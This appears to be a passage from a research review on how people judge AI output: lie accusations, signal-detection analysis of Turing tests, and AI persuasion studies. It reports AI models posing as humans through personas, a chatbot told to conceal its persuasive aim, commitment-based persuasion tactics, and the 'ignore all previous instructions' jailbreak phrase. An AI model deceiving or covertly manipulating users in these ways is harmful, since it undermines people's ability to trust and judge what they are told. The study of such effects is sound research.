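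Observers are not a neutral standard either. In *Deceptive realities*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues suggest that observers may also accept a liar's version of events, because they expect speakers to follow the norms of cooperative conversation. People who rate a chatbot's transcripts may likewise give it the benefit of the doubt.

### What an accusation costs

Accusations can be rare even when people know that half of the statements in a study are lies. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from an experiment in which 2,040 people each read one statement about a stranger's weekend plans and judged whether it was true. Readers earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and they knew that the writer was certain of a bonus only if the reader did not accuse them of lying.

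Among the 510 readers who had no other help, only 19% said the statement was a lie. They don't seem to have been hiding an ability to spot lies. Their verdicts were correct 46% of the time and their accusations 41% of the time, neither significantly different from chance.

Low accuracy doesn't rule out reluctance, though, because a reader with no idea whether a statement is true expects to earn the same from either verdict, and may choose the one that gives the writer money. Kindness can also sway a reader who suspects a lie. If the reader thinks the statement is a lie with probability *q*, an accusation earns £0.50 × *q* on average and a verdict of "true" earns £0.50 × (1 − *q*), so accusing is worth an extra £(*q* − 0.5). If an accusation would cost the writer £2, which was the bonus for a convincing lie, and the reader cares about a stranger's money a tenth as much as their own, the writer's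 loss counts as £0.20. The reader should then accuse only if *q* is above 0.7, so a reader who is 65% sure that the statement is a lie will call it true.

Asking readers for a probability as well as a verdict would have helped separate belief from kindness. Von Schenk and colleagues chose a yes-or-no answer because paying people for accurate probabilities is complicated and because people in everyday life either accuse someone or don't.

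Other readers had access to an algorithm that was right about 67% of the time. In one group, everyone saw its prediction, and 30% accused the writer of lying. That rate was 40% when the algorithm predicted a lie and 13% when it predicted the truth. In another group, readers could buy the prediction for £0.05, and 31% did. Among these buyers, 85% accused the writer when the algorithm predicted a lie and 6% did when it predicted the truth.

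The buyers were probably not people who were especially inclined to accuse. In another group, the researchers let readers ask for the prediction and then told them it was unavailable. Readers who had asked accused 28% of the time, not significantly more than the 21% among those who had not asked.

The algorithm could have raised accusations by changing what readers believed or by giving them something to blame if they were wrong. Von Schenk and colleagues consider both plausible. The evidence leans towards the first explanation. Readers who thought the algorithm was better than they were at spotting lies were more likely to buy its prediction, while those who said a false accusation would make them feel guilty were not. But readers answered those questions after giving their verdicts, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify what they had done.

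All the writers were people. If concern for the writers made these readers reluctant to accuse them, people should be more willing to accuse a chatbot, which has no bonus to lose. If the readers were instead inclined to believe what they read, an AI speaker might make little difference.

### Following advice one does not trust

People sometimes act on advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers as advisers and choosers. The chooser saw the prizes for two lotteries, each played by rolling a die, and the adviser's recommendation, then picked one. One lottery was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pretest preferred it. But many advisers would get a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery, and most of them recommended it. Some of these advisers had to disclose their interest in writing, ending with "so it is in my interest that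 you choose die B."

The disclosure reduced trust and increased compliance. In the first experiment, choosers whose adviser recommended the worse lottery rated how far the adviser had put the chooser's interests first, and the average fell from 3.35 out of 5 without the disclosure to 2.86 with it. Yet the share who followed the recommendation rose from 53% to 81%. Choosers with conflicted advisers still rated the better lottery as more attractive on average, so they hadn't come to prefer the worse prizes.

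The table covers only choosers whose adviser recommended the worse lottery. Unless it says otherwise, they chose in front of the adviser.

| Experiment | How the chooser learned of the adviser's interest | Took the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did not learn of it | 53% |
| 1 | From the adviser | 81% |
| 2, larger prizes | Did not learn of it | 36% |
| 2, larger prizes | From the adviser | 82% |
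| 3 | From the adviser | 84% |
| 3 | From the researchers | 52% |
| 4 | From the adviser | 92% |
| 4 | From the researchers, and the adviser knew this | 72% |
| 4 | From the researchers, and the adviser did not know | 47% |
| 5 | Did not learn of it; chose in private | 15% |
| 5 | From the adviser; chose in private | 59% |
| 5 | From the adviser; chose in front of the adviser | 88% |
| 5 | The same choosers, after the adviser had left | 50% |

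Trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of disclosure in the third and fourth experiments, so the large differences in compliance probably came from the social situation. The fifth experiment gives the clearest evidence, because the same people chose twice. Of those who took the worse lottery in front of an adviser who had disclosed an interest, 43% switched once the adviser was gone. Privacy did not completely remove the pressure, perhaps because the choosers knew the adviser's reward still depended on them.

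Sah and colleagues think the choosers mainly felt pressure to help the adviser. An adviser who says "I get a prize if you pick this one" is in effect asking for a favour, and choosers who heard this were more likely to say that they wanted to help and would feel uncomfortable refusing. This pressure is different from worrying that a refusal will look like an accusation.

Later experiments by the same researchers measured this worry, which they call insinuation anxiety. In one, 112 people imagined being a patient whose doctor recommended a clinical trial. When the doctor disclosed a referral fee, trust fell from 4.02 to 3.68 out of 5. Participants also agreed more strongly (3.13, up from 2.41) that turning down the advice would make the doctor think they saw him as biased. But they were no more willing to take the advice, and in two similar experiments disclosure made participants less willing.

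The researchers then tested 253 ferry passengers, using a real adviser and real money. Passengers could take $5 in cash or enter a lottery worth $4.72 on average. When the adviser recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. When he also disclosed that he would get a small bonus, 42% did, although they trusted him less. The increase came from women, whose rate rose from 15% to 47%, while the rate among men went from 32% to 29%. Insinuation anxiety rose only slightly overall, and the rise could easily be due to chance. So there is good evidence that people follow advice they distrust, but much weaker evidence that they do so to avoid signalling distrust.

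Researchers who record only whether users follow an AI's advice could therefore mistake falling trust for rising trust. It is less clear whether this often happens with chatbots, because a chatbot does not benefit from a prize and its users usually make their decisions alone. The effect seems more likely when a human salesperson or doctor uses an AI and stands to gain from its recommendation.

### Judging an AI's statements and explanations

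Several studies from 2025 and 2026 asked people to judge misleading AI output, but they recorded different things. Players in the detective game run by Candussio and colleagues had to make an accusation, and the rules had already given them a reason to be suspicious, so neither reluctance nor a failure to think about lying can easily explain why they did only slightly better than guessing. If the sessions were independent, the margin of error on their success rate is about five percentage points. Players averaged only 4.5 turns per session with the chatbots, so they may have had too little information.

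*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked whether an AI's answers were correct and gave participants a stake in judging them well. This comes close to measuring belief in the claim, because agreeing out of politeness could cost the participant something. It defines false trust as

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct.

Participants accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Explanations that gave only reasons in favour of an answer produced very high false trust, while those that gave reasons for and against it produced the lowest.

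The false trust measure depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 40 of 100 answers are wrong and someone accepts 70 answers at random, about 28 of those 70 will be wrong, so false trust is 40%. If only 10 of the 100 are wrong, a person who believes everything has false trust of 10%. Comparisons between kinds of explanation are fair only if wrong answers are equally common in each.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured reliance by counting how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's suggestion. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw a written explanation hardly distinguished good suggestions from bad ones, switching 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience did better with written explanations, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, but with bar charts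 they switched slightly more often when it was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). Someone who switches may believe the AI, or may be unsure and prefer not to overrule it.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) compared correct answers with valid explanations to wrong answers that the AI justified using the same template. Participants rated their trust, and high trust in a wrong answer counted as a successful attack. The researchers call this a behavioural measure, but it relies on what participants say about their trust. Politeness that raised both sets of ratings equally would cancel out in the comparison.

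The deceptiveness ratings come from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, in which overhearers scored 15 dialogues from each of four tasks, including a house viewing and a negotiation, from 1 (least) to 5 (most). It tested models including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is very old by late 2026, and the other four studies also predate the strongest current systems.

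None of the five studies varied whether the AI or anyone else would learn of the verdict, so they can't show how often people suspect an AI of lying but don't accuse it. The table lists what each study recorded and how reluctance to accuse might have affected those results.

| Study | What the verdict records | Possible effect of reluctance to accuse |
|---|---|---|
| Candussio and colleagues | Which AI the judge thinks is dishonest | Little, because players had to accuse one |
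| *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* | Belief in the claim | Small, because judges had a stake in being right and could reject an answer without calling the AI dishonest |
| *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* | Reliance on the AI's suggestion | More switching, if people feel awkward about overruling the AI |
| *When AI Persuades* | Self-reported trust | Higher ratings for right and wrong answers alike |
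| *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* | Overhearers' rating of deceptiveness | Little, because overhearers have no partner to offend |

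## Judging whether a partner is human

Calling a chat partner a machine is an accusation as well as a judgment, and it is embarrassing if the partner turns out to be a person. Turing test judges who hold back for that reason will make an AI look more human than they believe it is. The size of this distortion depends on whether they judge one partner at a time or choose between two.

### One partner or two

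In a two-party Turing test, the judge chats with one partner and then says whether it was a person or an AI. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* describes a test in which judges called OpenAI's GPT-4 human 54% of the time after five-minute chats. Although that is close to 50%, we can't tell whether the judges were guessing without knowing how often they called real people human. Wellyanto and colleagues give both rates for an earlier test of GPT-4. Judges called people human 66% of the time and the most successful version of GPT-4 49.7% of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

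In a three-party test, the judge chats with a person and an AI at the same time and picks the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, expect this version to be harder for the AI than a two-party test. The judge can compare the AI directly with a real person and knows that exactly one partner is a machine, whereas a judge in a two-party test might call everybody human.

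Suppose each conversation leaves the judge with an impression of how human the partner seemed. In a two-party test, the judge says "human" if the impression is strong enough. A judge who is reluctant to call anyone a machine will accept a weaker impression, and so will call more people and more AIs human. In a three-party test, the judge compares two impressions. If reluctance strengthens both equally, it doesn't change the result of the comparison.

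A judge's reluctance to call a partner a machine does not cancel out if it is stronger towards one partner than the other. A judge may find it harder to say this about a shy partner who apologises for slow typing than about one who gives curt answers. If the shy partner is the AI, it gains an advantage unrelated to what the judge believes.

### Measuring skill and reluctance separately

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates how well judges tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Let *H* be the share of human partners that a judge calls human, and *F* the share of AI partners that the judge calls human. The two measures are

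d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and larger proportions have larger values. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell people from AIs. A negative c means that the judge leans towards answering "human".

If a judge calls 80% of people and 60% of AIs human, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.6) is about 0.25, so d′ is about 0.59 and c is about −0.55. This judge has a modest ability to tell people from AIs and a clear lean towards answering "human". The table compares this judge with two others who have the same ability but different leans.

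| Judge | Calls people human | Calls AIs human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to say "AI" | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| No lean | 62% | 38% | 0.59 | 0 |
| Quick to say "AI" | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The AI passes as human three times as often with the first judge as with the last, although both are equally good at spotting it. In a three-party test, all three judges should do equally well, picking the real person about 66% of the time under the theory's usual assumptions (the proportion whose z-value is d′/√2). But if kindness towards the AI made it seem more human to a judge by 0.59 on the same scale, that judge would pick the AI and the person equally often, and the AI would seem indistinguishable from a person.

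We can't tell from c alone why a judge favors one answer, because a negative c could come from politeness or from a belief that most partners are people. The GPT-4 rates that Wellyanto and colleagues report work out to a d′ of about 0.42 and a c of about −0.20, which fits either explanation.

A much larger two-party test shows a similar lean towards answering "human". *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of "Human or Not?", an online game in which more than 1.5 million people held anonymous two-minute chats. Players were right 68% of the time overall but 60% of the time when the partner was a bot, so they must have been right about human partners more than 68% of the time. With *H* above 0.68 and *F* at 0.40, c is negative whatever the mix of partners. Players had little reason to spare a stranger's feelings in an anonymous game,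 so many probably believed they were talking with a person.

Giving judges several partners doesn't remove their tendency to answer "human" if they can still call every partner human. Di Maio and colleagues put people and LLMs together in chat rooms of four for three minutes, then asked everyone to name the humans. Nobody knew how many humans there were, so a judge who disliked calling anyone a machine could say that everyone in the room was human.

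### Results when judges had to choose

Jones and Bergen ran the UC San Diego test in which judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as judges and as human partners, and analysed 1,023 games. The results depended heavily on the AI's instructions. In the minimal version, they told GPT-4.5 only that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background such as recent news. In the "persona" version, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

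Some judges may have been guessing. To check for this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and judges usually recognised it. In a later round with 205 online workers, games lasted 15 minutes instead of five, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

| AI partner | Persona | Time limit | Judges who picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
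| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time. If they had seen no difference, they would have picked each about half the time, so they were noticing differences and drawing the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen suggest that GPT-4.5 matched judges' idea of a human better than the humans did. They add that the humans might have done equally well if they, like GPT-4.5, had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

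Most judges treated the test as an ordinary chat. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the partner was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When explaining their verdicts, they most often mentioned the partner's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%).

The most accurate judges either typed something strange, such as nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make an AI abandon its role. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that the unusual tactics may not explain the judges' accuracy, because more skilful judges may have been more likely to try them. Judges also tended to be right when they based their verdicts on how directly a partner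 handled questions, or on a partner not knowing something that an AI would know.

A Finnish test from May 2026 used a newer system, ChatGPT 5.2. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected it to do worse in Finnish because AI developers have less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. Each of the 36 judges sent questions to a person and to ChatGPT, saw both answers side by side, and guessed which was the human after every question and again at the end. ChatGPT had written its own instructions for playing a human, and it matched the length of its answers to the person's.

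Of the 36 judges, 17 were right and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because they gave their choice the lowest confidence rating. The score is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of judges. This gives (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03, where 1 would mean that every judge was right. With so few judges, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36, so Finnish judges may have some ability that this test was too small to detect.

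The judges' reasons show that many of them were honestly mistaken. In 23 rounds, judges explained their choice by citing colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Two of those choices were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided, mostly because the colloquial answer had come from ChatGPT. These judges noticed a real difference between the answers and reported what they believed it meant.

Of the 178 choices that judges made after individual questions, 42 (24%) had the lowest confidence rating. Without the rating, these 42 would have looked like firm beliefs about who was human.

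It is also useful to ask judges which of two partners is a particular person, because they can answer without insulting anyone by calling them a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues built an AI from ten years of one researcher's messages and asked his friends and colleagues which of two partners was really him. In 7 of 10 rounds they picked the AI over another friend who was impersonating him, and in 13 of 20 they picked him over the AI. Both results could easily be due to chance.

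### Judges who only read or listen

In an early study, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had people and language models read transcripts of Turing tests, and GPT-4 was judged human more often than real people were. This suggests that politeness isn't the main reason judges call AIs human. If it were, people who only read the transcripts should be much harder to fool, because they don't face the same social pressure. However, readers can't ask their own questions, so they may have less information than the original judges.

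In *Beyond pass or fail* (October 2026), Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a judge may fail to tell the AI from the human. The texts may contain no clues, or the judge may not use the clues they contain. In the study, 3,824 people each read a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some had to pick the human's answer and the others the AI's.

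A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. People did much worse with GPT-5. They still treated long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked well for GPT-4 but no longer did, and they made little use of typing errors and punctuation. GPT-5 used these clues well when it was the judge.

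| Judges | Answers to tell apart | d′ when picking the AI | d′ when picking the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human and GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | Human and GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | Human and GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People were better at finding the AI's answer than the human's, even though picking one of two answers also identifies the other. The wording of the question therefore made a difference even without a partner to accuse. If researchers tried to detect politeness in a live test by asking some judges "which is the human?" and others "which is the machine?", a similar difference would not prove that judges were being polite, even though only the second question requires an accusation.

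Zhao and colleagues use the same formulas for d′ and c, but they count how often people chose the first answer when it was correct and when it wasn't. Their c therefore measures a bias towards the first or second answer, not reluctance to call something an AI.

Live conversations also contain clues that people don't use. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, picked the human conversation 89% of the time, compared with 78% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The people who had held the conversations were right in 55% of the same games. The best automated judges were newer than the AIs they judged, which may have helped them. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which GPT-5.5 and Claude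 Opus 4.6 identified every time.

Listeners can also mistake people for machines. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, collected 2,968 judgements of short recorded dialogues. Listeners called the human speakers human 87% of the time in English but only 70% of the time in Chinese. They called the nine AI speech systems human between 7% and 31% of the time. These systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may pass as human more often.

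The same kind of error occurred outside the laboratory when online listeners heard a restaurant call linked to Google Duplex, the automated telephone booking system, and took the human caller for a machine. People who have heard that software makes such calls may expect to hear it, and then treat an ordinary stiff phrase or odd pause as proof. Judges therefore don't always lean towards "human", though one call can't show how common this error is.

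### When nobody mentions a machine

Everyone in the tests above knew that a partner or speaker might be an AI. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) also tested people who had no such warning. The study used an *echoborg*, the paper's term for a person who repeats a chatbot's words aloud, usually while receiving them through a hidden earpiece.

In one study, 41 people thought they were taking part in research on how strangers talk. They spoke for ten minutes with a partner whose words all came from a chatbot. About half met an echoborg, a person who speaks the chatbot's words, face to face, and the rest read the replies on a screen. Before mentioning computers, an interviewer asked whether they had any suspicions. Of the 21 people who had read the replies, 14 said they felt they had spoken to a computer or robot, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met the echoborg.

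Yet both groups had found their partner very mechanical, with average ratings of 2.95 for the replies on a screen and 2.70 for the echoborg on a scale from 1 (very mechanical) to 10 (very human-like). Most people who met the echoborg noticed that something was wrong and explained it in another way. Fifteen told the interviewer that their partner seemed to be acting or giving scripted answers. *The Body That Speaks*, a later overview of this research, adds that some people put the behaviour down to a personality disorder or social anxiety.

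A researcher who asked only about machines would have concluded that the echoborg fooled 85% of the people who met it, but from the ratings alone might have thought it fooled hardly anyone. People were willing to tell an interviewer that their partner was putting on an act, so politeness toward the partner doesn't easily explain the gap. More likely, they never considered a machine because they were looking at a human face, much as telemarketers who hadn't been warned thought Lenny was a confused old man.

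People did far better with a warning. In another of Corti and Gillespie's studies, judges knew that one of their two partners was a chatbot. They typed questions to both and heard two people speak the answers. Eighteen of 20 correctly picked the human, as did all 21 judges who read the answers on a screen. The figure without a warning was 3 of 20, but the warning was not the only difference. The warned judges could compare the chatbot with a real person and had to choose between them, while the others had to think of a machine by themselves. Corti and Gillespie also did not randomly assign people to receive a warning.

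The verdicts changed again when participants in a further study were told that their partner was either repeating a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. Of the 28 who met an echoborg, 22 (79%) decided that the person was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 (37%) who read the replies on a screen. The instructions had led participants to expect strange conversation, so strange replies no longer showed them that the words came from a chatbot.

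These studies used Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose, chatbots that were far less fluent than LLMs. People would notice fewer oddities in an echoborg who spoke a current model's words, so an even smaller proportion might suspect a machine unprompted.

### Politeness when the task is to catch a machine

Politeness has much less room to influence judgments in a three-party test than in ordinary conversation. Jones, quoted in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models", and because the game requires suspicion, being suspicious isn't insulting. Judges gave their verdicts on a form after the chat, and nobody received feedback between rounds. Judges also had to call one of their two partners a machine, so fear of insulting a person gave them a good reason to choose carefully but no reason to favour the AI.

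Courtesy would also have to be implausibly strong to explain the 73% result. If judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, courtesy would have to favour GPT-4.5 over the human by about 0.87 on the d′ scale. If they had the same modest ability as the judges in the worked example (a d′ of 0.59) but courtesy hid it, the difference would have to be about 1.5.

Automated judges also did worse when the AI had a persona, which suggests a simpler explanation. Hager and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time about AIs without a persona and 59% of the time about AIs with one. Human judges' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. Claude only read transcripts and had no partner to be polite to, so the persona must have disguised many of the clues. The human judges' expectations could explain why their accuracy fell further, from chance to below it. For example, some judges picked ELIZA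 because it was unpleasant, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

Politeness may do more harm when judges choose their questions than when they give their verdicts. Typing nonsense or ordering a partner to ignore their instructions is rude if the partner is a person, and few judges did it, although those who did were the most accurate. A judge who sticks to friendly small talk may collect weak evidence and then honestly report a mistaken belief, which changing the verdict form would not correct. Researchers could randomly assign some judges to ask strange questions to find out how much this matters, and whether the questions themselves help or better judges happen to choose them.

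## Changed minds and polite agreement in persuasion studies

Unlike Turing test judges, participants in most persuasion studies aren't asked to catch a machine. They give an opinion, chat with an AI that argues for one side, and then give their opinion again. On average, they end up closer to the AI's side. Some have changed their minds, while others may only be granting that the AI made a decent case. Most of the evidence comes from LLMs, including several released in 2026, so it needs less extrapolation than the research on repair or suspicion probes. The main exception is the work on demand effects.

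### What the control group takes care of

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measures the effect of a persuasive chat about British politics in the usual way, as the difference in average opinion between people who had the chat and a control group that did not, with opinions measured afterwards.

In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. Suppose that in such a study, average support for a policy starts at 40 out of 100 in both groups, then rises to 54 after the persuasive chat and 42 after the neutral one. The effect is 12 points, because the comparison removes the two points that both groups gained. Those two points might come from answering the same question twice or from feeling agreeable after a pleasant chat.

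A control group does not correct for courtesy towards an argument. If 4 of the 14 points came from people who thought it would be rude to give the AI no credit, those points still count towards the measured effect, because the control group heard no argument to be polite about. Ratings can also understate a real change of mind, since someone who wrote 40 may not want to look fickle by writing 65 a quarter of an hour later.

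### Telling participants what to expect

Persuasion studies are also open to demand effects. When participants answer the same question before and after reading an argument, those who want the study to succeed, like the participants in Orne's pact of ignorance, can easily guess which answer would help.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) devised a way to bound how much people's guesses about what the researcher wants can distort their answers. Researchers can't stop people from guessing, but they can push the guesses in a known direction by telling some participants that they expect high answers and others that they expect low ones. If these hints shift answers at least as much as people's own guesses would, the average answer people would have given without thinking about the researcher lies between the two groups' averages.

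In the example above, suppose that after the persuasive chat, people expecting high answers average 55 and those expecting low ones average 52, while after the neutral chat the averages are 43 and 41, respectively. The smallest effect consistent with these figures is 52 − 43 = 9 points and the largest is 55 − 41 = 14, so demand could not account for most of the change.

De Quidt and colleagues used 11 standard tasks from economics experiments, such as dividing money with a stranger, and nudged one group to answer high and another to answer low. With mild hints, the two groups' answers differed by about 0.13 standard deviations on average. When the researchers told people outright that answering high or low would be doing the researchers a favour, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations.

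Mummolo and Peterson (2019) studied survey experiments, which are closer to persuasion studies. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected, which did not change the results. Even offering participants money to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce a demand effect. Participants seem neither very eager to give researchers the results they expect nor good at doing so.

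Comparing these figures with an AI's effect requires putting them on the same scale. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot from July 2026 raised British adults' support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100, and the reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 27 points. A mild hint would then shift answers by about 3.5 points, and a plea for a favour by about 16. An ordinary demand effect could therefore explain perhaps a quarter of the change, while an effect as strong as the plea's could explain all of it. However, none of the tasks behind these estimates involved a conversation with an AI, so they are weak evidence of how courteous people are to a partner who has just spent ten minutes making a case.

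The same experiment comes close to a demand test for a current system. A control group saw no AI label, a second group saw the label, and a third saw the label and also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. All three groups talked with the persuasive chatbot, so the 12.6 points are a before-and-after change, without a neutral conversation for comparison. The label made no real difference (13.1 points), which is unsurprising because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Among people who had read the instructions, the change was 6.3 points.

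Telling people which side the chatbot would take halved the change in their answers. If they had mainly wanted to give the expected answer, this information should have made agreement easier. But the instructions reveal the chatbot's aim, not the researchers' hypothesis, and people who read that a chatbot will covertly try to manipulate them may well conclude that a good participant resists. Some of the drop could therefore be a demand effect towards resisting. Participants who read the instructions did report arguing back more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and sent slightly more messages.

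### Courtesy towards the partner

People reading a written message have no conversation partner to be polite to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared conversations with single messages written by the same models. GPT-4o's conversations had 2.94 points more effect than its messages, an increase of 41%, which implies roughly 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. Politeness towards the AI could therefore explain about three points of the conversation's effect, but hardly the other seven. It may explain none of those three, since an AI in conversation can also answer the reader's objections.

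Another check is to make the AI seem more human. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of their AIs to short messages sent at a human debater's pace. Participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person, rated these AIs 7.5 points more human-like than the fast, long-winded ones, but the slower AIs changed opinions by 4.2 points less. This is evidence against the idea that people conceded out of politeness to a fellow human. It is not decisive, because people also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood in them.

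A cleaner design keeps the AI the same and changes only what participants believe about it. Boissin and colleagues (2025) had an LLM argue against conspiracy theories and told some participants it was a human. Belief in the theories fell by similar amounts either way. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant debated an LLM about topics such as the best time of day to exercise, but some thought they were debating another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

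If people are politer to other people than to AI, politeness would predict the opposite result. Tomaino suggests that arguing with an AI seems pointless. In pilot studies, people described AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having one that was fixed in advance. On his account, this gave them little reason to defend their own side and left them more open to the other. If he is right, a user who types "oh, okay" to a chatbot may be saving effort, so the lack of argument is a poor sign that they believe the claim. They may still end up believing it, partly because they didn't argue.

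Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were false (0.05). Most people probably missed the falsehoods, rather than noticing them and being too polite to complain. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much opinion change as accurate ones, and people who silently recognised a falsehood should not have found it persuasive.

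### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion studies use measures that courtesy could affect very differently. Hölbling and colleagues' December 2025 meta-analysis combined attitude measures including changes of opinion, support for a policy, agreement with a statement and ratings of how effective a message seemed. Its only result classed as behaviour comes from a quiz that measured whether people went along with the persuader's answer.

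The meta-analysis converts all such results into standard deviations so that it can average them. This puts support for a policy in the same units as ratings of how effective a vaccination message seems, even though a reader can rate a message as effective without being persuaded by it. Hölbling and colleagues found almost no overall difference between LLMs and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations), but results varied between studies much more than chance would explain. They tested whether the model, the conversation format or the subject explained this variation, but not whether the type of outcome did.

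Those results all compare an AI with a person. If participants were equally polite to both, politeness cancels out and the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much either persuader changed anyone's mind. An average of 0.02 would also be expected if neither persuader had changed anyone's mind.

### Money and signatures

People can agree on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues used a stricter test that measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. After a text conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more and those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3p more.

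People don't usually give away a fifth of a bonus just to keep their questionnaire answers consistent, so agreement that costs nothing can't fully explain the result. The result is weaker evidence against social pressure, which led many people in Sah and colleagues' lottery experiments to give up a better prize. Just after a friendly ten-minute talk about sick or hungry children, a participant may find it awkward to keep the whole pound, and participants rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable than the canvassers.

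*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested persuasion without a conversation. Participants read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, without knowing that GPT-4.5 had written half of them. They could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In a second experiment, where the human writers competed for a prize, AI posts averaged 13.3% and human posts 10.5%.

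Nobody in these experiments could have been favouring an AI or sparing a partner's feelings. But the stakes were tiny, and because everyone saw appeals, the difference shows which posts attracted more money, not whether the posts increased giving. People's ratings of the posts' persuasiveness correlated only modestly with how much they donated (0.34 and 0.38), which is another reason not to treat such ratings as a substitute for behaviour.

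In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AIs talk to people about real British petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation, which is more personal than giving ten cents. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

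In the first experiment, however, the versions of the conversation that most increased support for the petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures (a correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions). With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, so a moderate link may exist. But the two effects also occurred mostly in different people, with opinions changing among those who had not supported the petition and the extra signatures coming from those who already had.

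A signature is therefore good evidence that someone was not just being agreeable on a rating scale, but poor evidence that the AI changed their mind. Some signatures may even come from a kind of politeness, since a person who has typed "yes, I'll sign" would be embarrassed to back out. One of the AI's strategies led people through a series of small commitments to an explicit pledge, and it raised signing by 20.6 points, compared with 16.2 for information about the issue.

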